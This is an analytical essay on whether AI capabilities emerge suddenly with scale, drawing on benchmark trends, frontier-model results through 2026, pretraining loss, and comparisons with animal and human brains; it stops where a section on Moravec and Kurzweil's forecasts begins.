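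The rule failed when Howe designed a language to defeat it. In this language, looking at the previous token was useful in itself, so the head appeared even in models that could never learn induction, and all ten gave false alarms. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement in copying, removed the false alarms. The fixed delay of 975 steps also did not hold in general. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) more than doubled it. A proportion worked better than a fixed number of steps. Across 80 runs, the warning came after about 84% of the time induction took to appear.

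The same order of events occurs in models that other groups trained. In a copy of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved early in training, Howe found the warning head but no sign of induction. Induction was present in the next copy examined. The method only works for an ability whose components researchers already know. It also forecasts when an ability will appear during one training run, but a developer deciding whether to build a larger model needs to know what that model will be able to do when training ends.

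### Whether different tasks jump together

The list that Wei and colleagues compiled gives only weak support for breadth, the claim that many tasks jump at about the same scale. The whole list runs from 8.9×10^19 to 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a factor of 28,000, yet 15 of the 22 entries with a compute figure lie between 1.3×10^23 and 5×10^23 FLOP, a factor of about four. But ten of those 15 abilities first appeared in the largest model of their family, and for nine of the ten, the next model down had used less than a tenth of the compute. Several companies had built top models of similar size, so abilities would have clustered there even if their true thresholds were more than a factor of ten apart.

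BIG-Bench gives a broader sample, because its authors did not choose the tasks for their jumps. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks by how performance changed with scale:

| Pattern | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| Jumped in the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 |
| Jumped only in a PaLM model | 42 |
| Stayed at chance in every model | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy or worse with scale | 40 |

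Only about a third of the tasks jumped, and not all in the same models. Two of the researchers classified the tasks by eye, mostly from the kinds of scores that can create jumps, so the true share may be lower. They found no clear pattern in which types of task jumped. A relatively low share of arithmetic tasks did, although arithmetic was one of the first examples of emergence.

The controlled experiments are also evidence against a single threshold for sudden abilities. Du and colleagues found that exams and maths problems started to improve at the same loss, but their other eight tests had no threshold. Baherwani and colleagues found that even the same ability appeared at different times in models that differed only in their random seeds. If all-or-nothing scoring causes a jump, the position of the jump depends on the length of the answer, which varies widely between tasks.

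Tasks are more likely to reach their thresholds together when they depend on the same missing skill. A model that learns to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter of an option may suddenly score above zero in dozens of subjects, and one that learns induction can copy many kinds of pattern.

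## What frontier models did as compute grew, 2020 to 2026

The models in these experiments were much smaller than the ones people use now. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took roughly 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3 in 2020. Results from such frontier models show whether many tasks became possible at about the same time, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, because developers changed their methods as well as using more compute.

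### How sudden the gains were

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives 36 seconds for the first ChatGPT model, from 2022. By November 2025 the length had reached 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

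That is thirteen doublings in under seven years, or about one every six months. METR originally estimated one every seven months, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recount. CivAI found that four leading models of 2025 arrived only one to three months ahead of the trend implied by that estimate. Opus 4.5 was further ahead, so the trend was probably getting steeper, but extending the original trend would still have led to the expectation that models could handle tasks of a few hours at around that time.

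The trend is more certain than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were the most skilled, a possible bias that remains untested. By November 2026, METR was reporting that capabilities were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

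The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, also rose steadily. Epoch AI recorded a rise in seven steps from 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The largest step was 2.8 points, not much more than the uncertainty in a single score. Jumps on individual tests could average out if they came at different times, but simultaneous jumps on a large group of tests would show up in the index. The smooth rise is therefore evidence against breadth in its strict form.

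Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks more like a jump. The index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models scored about 21% in the same comparison, so the rise passed through intermediate scores. The index also gives no credit for work that is almost good enough, which would hide early progress.

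FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems. By September 2026 they solved 94%, as Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. These two scores are 22 months apart, so they can't show whether the rise was sudden.

Steady gains can still feel abrupt to users. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that small improvements had taken the models of November 2025 across an "invisible capability line", putting many harder coding problems within reach. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a researcher at the company attributes this feeling to reliability. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of its steps finishes a 100-step job 13% of the time, and cutting that error rate to 0.5% raises the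 completion rate to 61%.

### The wave of mathematical results

In mid-2025, the most impressive result in AI mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Eighteen months later, the most impressive results were in research mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. In that earlier period, they never resolved more than four in a year.

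A count of this kind tends to jump even if ability rises smoothly. Mathematicians take a problem off the list once someone solves it, so the list holds only problems that the best of them have failed to solve. A model can progress from arithmetic to school contests to FrontierMath without solving any of them. Once it passes the best human mathematicians in some respect, many problems that had been open for decades become solvable in a short time. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) records mathematicians' surprise, which fits this explanation. Tim Santens, for example, had considered one of the new results "complete science fiction".

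Open math problems do not seem to all become solvable at the same level of ability. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 of them and released the resulting papers on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined those papers. The model produced results on 372 problems. About 63% of these results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. If one level of ability were enough for all of them, it would have solved nearly all or almost none.

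Even the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, was solved in stages. It concerns certain zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the whole hypothesis.

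The evidence suggests that AI systems are good at more than finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones over the past decade.

### Larger models or better reasoning

From 2020 to 2026, developers pretrained larger models, added reinforcement learning on reasoning, let models use more computation for each answer, and found better algorithms and data for all three. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as letting the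 model access it.

Two of OpenAI's releases in early 2025 come close to an experiment on the first two changes. GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute but no training in long reasoning. The company's o3-mini was a small model that did have it. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) compares both with GPT-4o, an ordinary model from 2024:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
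| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 82% | 85% | 81% |

The larger model improved on everything, while the reasoning model improved far more on mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, and not at all on general knowledge.

GPT-4o and o3 are a closer match. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of this 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. The gain is nearly twice as large as the rise in the ECI record over the following eleven months.

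The pattern holds for OpenAI's models over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from training done after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the exception, predicting text about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Its larger pretraining run had therefore worked, but it brought less visible benefit than reasoning did.

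The effects of reinforcement learning are hard to separate from those of inference compute, because reasoning models also generate much more text before they answer. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time these models appeared, but several changes came within the same few months. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. This suggests that the new training helped most with the kinds of work it covered.

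Some of the gains depended on spending more per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues otherwise for METR's tasks. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. OpenAI's mathematical results support Redwood's view, since most of them took about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. The result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception and probably took far more computing.

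In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that progress became about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If so, a new method caused the change, and its timing depended more on company decisions than on reaching a particular amount of compute. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write the code for new models.

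In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure pretraining's contribution directly. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each one's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (35% to 75%) would have happened without better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

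### A steep fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. The company's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Similarly, according to Weights & Biases, GPT-4.5's developers tracked loss in preference to benchmarks, and small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

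OpenAI measured its models' loss on part of its own code that they had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

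Most of that fall happened in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should slow down. If compute grows by the same factor every year, each year removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss, and less of it remains each time. In the notation of the scaling law, with *g* for the yearly growth factor of training compute, the rate at which loss falls is:

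α × ln(g) × (L − L∞)

For loss to fall seven times as fast with the same method, ln(g) would have to be at least seven times as large, which means raising *g* to at least the seventh power. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, like the industry's largest training runs, it would have had to start growing 78,000-fold a year, which no company could manage. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 17-fold a year would be enough, and a company with plenty of chips being used for other work might manage that for a short time.

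gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like the second case happened. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In about March 2026 it solved its problems, applied two years of improvements at once and then trained larger models in quick succession on hardware it already had. This would be a real example of a hardware overhang for training, because OpenAI had chips that its pretraining methods could not yet use well.

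Part of the acceleration may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures do not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Others have pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the curve, though OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. Ivanov's results reduce the concern about code, because losses on code, web pages and other text moved closely together in the open-weight models, and the main result was the same whichever was used.

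Capability scores did not accelerate in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December note in which METR says that OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend but the ECI and METR's own capability index do not. METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Loss would not reflect this, since it measures only the pretrained model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, which has also fallen over time.

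OpenAI associates levels of loss with abilities. It forecasts further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a range that a model at 0.76 would approach in about five months at the 2026 rate. But OpenAI linked the earlier level of 0.76 to mathematics only after the results came in. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

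### Whether these were existing algorithms

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss stayed almost constant. The gains came from a stage of training that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not have in that form. Because the method changed, these gains do not support the strict form of sufficiency.

In a looser sense, the gains in reasoning might count as an effect of more compute. Reinforcement learning is decades old, but it may have needed a good enough pretrained model before it could improve reasoning. It can strengthen only attempts that succeed, so it can't help with a problem the model never solves. More pretraining compute could therefore have made an old method useful for reasoning for the first time, much as faster hardware made neural networks useful for recognising photographs. Frontier models are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show how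 much pretraining was needed.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, describes the arrival of long reasoning as a sudden jump in mathematical ability and expects many more such jumps. He also argues that AI still lacks good enough algorithms. He estimates that developers already have as much computing power as a brain uses, both to train a model and to run it, and at least as much data for most tasks. He concludes that AI would already have been superhuman in 2025 if known algorithms were as good as the brain's. This conclusion depends on his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. If the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, its lifetime compute would be 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times what Grok 4's training took, and a shortage of compute could explain why AI still falls short of the brain.

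The fall in loss in 2026 supports sufficiency only if it came mainly from larger training runs. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that more efficient use of compute has been a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, developers were improving their algorithms quickly. According to gw, they were enlarging training runs and improving algorithms at the same time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP in place of dates. This would help settle the question, because models trained with the same method should lie on one smooth curve, and models with better algorithms would fall below it.

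### Moravec's paradox

Progress has also been uneven. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox, that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving. He explained that evolution had spent a billion years improving perception and movement, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at reasoning and find it hard.

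Building on this, Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that evolution must have worked on the brain's general design and learning methods, because the human genome holds far too little information to specify the strength of every synapse. Each person has to learn the rest. Current AI systems use at least as much compute as a brain and much more data, so where people still do better, the brain probably has better algorithms.

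Erdil expects these algorithms to be best for skills that are both old and important to survival, because evolution has had the time and the pressure to improve them. Animal communication is very old, but there has been less pressure to improve it, since being good at it brings little advantage when other animals are bad at it. As a rough test, he suggests that a task should be easier to automate if the best people far outdo the average, because people differ little in skills that evolution has perfected.

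In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would take over abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, and much writing and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The results in mathematics since then fit the order he predicted well.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would need a representative sample of tasks, but researchers ignore two large groups. Tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are uninteresting to them, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, offer no progress to report. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox is bound to look true when researchers consider only those. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks made rapid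 progress on it around 2012.

The essay explains the unevenness differently, saying that AI improves fastest where its answers can be checked quickly and accurately. This explanation fits mathematics as well as Erdil's does, because a computer can check a formal proof. It fits the Remote Labor Index less well, because people have to judge that work. The essay also describes scientific research as still very much unsolved for AI, which is no longer true of mathematics.

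Its point about the choice of tasks also applies to AI benchmarks. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that models fail now but might soon manage, and rarely include tasks that seem hopeless. If scores on a set of benchmarks all rise within two years, progress can therefore look broader than it is.

### Robots in 2026

Recent robotics results suggest that machines are still worse at moving than at reasoning, but that the gap is shrinking. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. This is some evidence that the model's abilities are broad, because it is known mainly for writing and programming but could also control a simulated body. But the score is far below what leading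 models get on FrontierMath, and a simulation leaves out many difficulties of working with real objects and motors.

Specialised models have done better on narrower work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a line handling 1,000 parts a day would still need about 40 corrections daily. The demonstration is also weak evidence of what scale alone can do, because Google designed the model for robots.

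Neither result shows why robots lag. Erdil's theory is that the brain has better algorithms for movement. But robots also have much less recorded experience to learn from than language models have text, and Erdil says a shortage of data can delay AI progress on a task whether or not evolution gave people an advantage at it.

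## Comparison across species: did a larger brain unlock human abilities?

A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and a similar structure, yet only humans have science and advanced technology. Some writers take this as evidence for the threshold hypothesis, because enlarging an existing design seems to have produced many new abilities at once. The argument holds only if the brain grew without much redesign and if that growth caused the new abilities, rather than something else about human life.

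### Counting neurons

For decades textbooks said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without citing a source. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster way to count neurons. They break up brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, then count the nuclei in small samples. A stain that sticks to the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons.

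Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that different groups of mammals follow different rules. In rodents, neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. In primates they stay about the same size, and the brain becomes only 11 times as heavy. She used these rules to predict what a 1.5-kilogram brain would contain:

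| Neurons | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain has only 8% fewer neurons in total than predicted for a primate, so Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. The prediction is less accurate for individual parts of the brain. The cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted, while the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has more than predicted.

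The measured total is also less certain than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men's brains, and that the measurements are compatible with an average between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second group used the same method on five women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. Even so, the brain with the fewest neurons of these nine had five times as many as the rodent rule predicts.

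Herculano-Houzel predicted the figures for chimpanzees (28 billion neurons) and gorillas (33 billion) from the primate rule rather than counting them. For the cortex alone, Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. It also reports that the prefrontal region, which handles planning and abstract thought, holds the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates.

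The increase happened in stages. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel uses skull sizes to estimate 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. By these estimates, Neanderthals had about as many neurons as living people, but they had no science. *Homo sapiens* also had none for most of its roughly 300,000 years. A brain of this size may be necessary for science, but it was clearly not enough.

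The chapter also suggests why other apes kept smaller brains. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. Modern humans have 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, so they need about 360 more kilocalories a day, which cooked food could supply but a raw diet might not. Other apes may therefore have lacked the energy for more neurons, even if more neurons would have helped them.

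### Elephants and whales

Elephants have larger brains than people, so they are a good test of whether the number of neurons explains human abilities. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that one African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. This refuted Herculano-Houzel's 2013 expectation that humans had more neurons than any other animal. However, 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

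Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, and suggested that the elephant's huge cerebellum controls its trunk. This is plausible, but they settled on the cortex alone after seeing that the total neuron count did not fit the elephant, so the elephant data are more the source of the revised hypothesis than a test of it.

Whales provided a fairer test. Earlier studies counted cells in thin slices of tissue and estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group predicted that even the pilot whale would have only about 3 billion. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, then found 3.2 billion in a minke whale's cortex, fewer than in any great ape,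 as the revised hypothesis requires. The result comes from one animal and from the group that made the prediction, and nobody has yet recounted a pilot whale's neurons by this method.

### Brain size and test scores

Neuron counts matter here only if they correlate with cognitive ability. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) using a general score for cognitive ability that they had derived from many earlier experiments. According to Grand Valley State University, they tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted that score. The best predictors were the size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. Measures that corrected for body size predicted it less well.

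In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Deaner cautions that the study had too few species to settle the question and that some correction for body size is probably needed, since elephants and whales would otherwise have to be smarter than people.

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested a much wider range of animals, giving two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In the other test, an animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched someone move the food to another and had to search there instead of in the first. Absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to body size.

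There were exceptions. Elephants had the largest brains in the study but did badly. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may have too few prefrontal neurons for such tasks, though her group's count did not determine how many they have. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, compared with 400 for a chimpanzee's. The ravens did as well as chimpanzees, so the test does not require a brain anywhere near human size.

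Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, are more sceptical of neuron counts in general. They accept that counts correlate with some abilities but find the relationship too noisy to predict what a species can do. Body mass explains about 90% of the variation in primates' forebrain neuron counts, which makes it hard to tell whether extra neurons support thinking or a larger body. The evidence within species is mixed, since guppies bred for larger brains do better on some tests but mice with more neurons do not.

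Caspar and colleagues also consider it implausible that adding unspecified neurons "unlocks" abilities. Herculano-Houzel speculated in 2009 that, because neurons work in combination, ability might rise exponentially with their number and cross thresholds. Neither study of test scores supports the idea of thresholds. Both found that animals with larger brains generally scored higher, which can happen without any threshold.

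### A large return on a small change

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence about how much ability each further improvement to a mind brings (its returns). Brains have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and the two lines separated only about six or seven million years ago. If each gain in ability had taken far more evolution than the one before, humans should have gained little since the split. Instead, they went on to build cities and spacecraft, so Yudkowsky infers that returns did not diminish sharply.

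The comparison across species supports the threshold hypothesis less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky's own outline of the work, *New report*, attributes most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans to "improved software", which in AI terms means a better algorithm. If he is right, modest changes in design can have large effects, which counts against the idea that known algorithms are enough with more computing power. Cell counts can't settle the matter because they don't show how the cells are connected or how they learn.

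Christiano replied in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at designing tools would have gained little from it, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. Once those skills began to help survival and reproduction, selection could quickly produce those improvements. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities, so they would notice a weak version of one and improve it. On this account, the jump came from a change in what evolution selected for, and AI progress should be smoother.

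The reply depends on developers not overlooking anything important for long. They have sometimes overlooked important things for a while, and were slow to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning, for example. But that delay lasted years, in a field where many companies were looking for improvements, and it is hard to imagine one lasting as long as evolution's did.

Progress in AI gives another reason for doubt. Training compute tripled nearly seven times from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but combined test scores showed no single jump like the one between chimpanzees and people. Tripling compute evidently does not have such an effect in general, though it could still do so at a particular point that AI has not reached, or has passed without anyone recognising it.

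### Knowledge that builds up over generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of human ability to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that individuals are less impressive than they seem and depend on techniques that no one person could have invented. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people lived well in the same place because they had inherited knowledge of how to find and prepare the food there.

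In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. The comparison favours the children somewhat, because the experimenters were human. Even so, the results suggest that young children are far ahead mainly in the skills they need to learn from others.

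A small advantage in learning from others can have a very large effect over time. Suppose that each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of all the techniques it knows. The number known levels off at:

10 ÷ (1 − share passed on)

If half the techniques survive, the group never knows more than 20. The limit rises to 100 if 90% survive and to 1,000 if 99% do. If none are lost, the number grows without limit. Gradual improvements in individuals' ability to learn can therefore greatly increase what the group can do.

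This would explain why people with modern brains went so long without science, and why so many abilities seem to have arrived together, since medicine, engineering and mathematics all depend on accumulated knowledge. But it makes the human case a poor model for what happens when developers enlarge an AI system. Language models already learn from the writing of millions of people, so they have had most of the benefit of accumulated culture from the start. They could gain more by passing on their own discoveries, but that would depend on how people use them as well as on their size.

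### What fits in a genome

The genome limits how much of a brain's ability evolution could supply directly. Erdil assumes 100 trillion synapses and one byte for the strength of each, or 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes (Erdil's figure is 400). The brain's synapses would need more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome holds, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

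Erdil concludes that genes can specify only the brain's general design, its learning method and some basic instincts. In AI terms, evolution corresponds to choosing a network's design and training method, and childhood to the training run. This is an objection to the "evolution anchor", a forecasting method that counts all the computation in evolution as training.

The argument rules out a genome that lists synapses one by one, but a genome could still encode simple rules that set millions of them at once, just as a short computer program can draw a detailed picture. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so some of its brain's circuits must work with almost no training.

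The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, most of which probably have no effect, so the differences cannot encode a large new program for the human brain. A small genetic change could easily have made the brain bigger, since two extra rounds of cell division in the embryo would more than triple the number of neurons. But a small change could also alter how synapses change during learning, and the size of the genetic difference does not show which mattered more.

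### Multiplying computing power by learning time

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed that ability in both animals and machines depends on the number of operations a brain or network performs per second, multiplied by the time it spends learning. Cannell sees no sign of a major new structure in the human brain and thinks there was too little time for one to evolve. In his account, people are more capable than other animals because they have large brains and long childhoods, which then made culture possible.

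For brains, Cannell counts 100 operations per second for each synapse, up to the age of maturity (about 30 years for a person). A honey bee with a billion synapses that matures in a million seconds gets 10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17. The last column below counts one operation per second instead, which is closer to how often neurons actually fire:

| System | Operations while learning (Cannell) | At one operation per synapse per second |
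|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | 10^9 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^15 |
| AlexNet (recognises images) | 5×10^17 | unchanged |
| Lizard | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 5×10^20 | unchanged |
| Cat | 2×10^21 | 2×10^19 |
| Raven | 2×10^22 | 2×10^20 |
| GPT-3 (language model) | 3×10^23 | unchanged |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^23 |

The order of the six animals is sensible, but this is a weak test. Ranking them by number of synapses alone gives the same order, so these cases do not show that learning time matters.

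The comparison between animals and machines depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. Cannell uses the higher figure because he thinks each of the brain's occasional spikes accomplishes as much as about a hundred operations in a present-day network. If he is wrong, GPT-3 had more training than a person. Cannell also accepts that it is hard to compare systems with different abilities. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, ranks below a cat in his column, although no cat can play Go.

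Newer AI systems allow a stricter test. Training Grok 4 took fifty times the compute Cannell estimates for a person, so by his rule it should have been more capable than people in general. A few months after its release, even the best AI agent fell short of professionals on nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Cannell applies the rule only to systems with sufficiently flexible and efficient algorithms, so this result may not refute it. But with that condition, compute and time are no longer enough by themselves, and the rule is hard to refute unless someone measures efficiency separately.

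The account can easily be adjusted to fit different neuron counts for whales. When Cannell wrote, the best available count gave pilot whales more than twice as many cortical neurons as people. He attributed the whales' lack of technology to their faster growth and to an ocean that offers little to learn from and few uses for tools. If the newer prediction of about 3 billion neurons is right, the rule doesn't need those explanations.

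## Forecasts built on brain compute, and how they fared

Cannell's rule ranks existing minds by brain compute. Forecasters have also used brain compute to predict dates, some of which have now passed. Each forecast predicts when machines will perform as many operations as a brain and what those machines will be able to do, and either prediction can come true without the other.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

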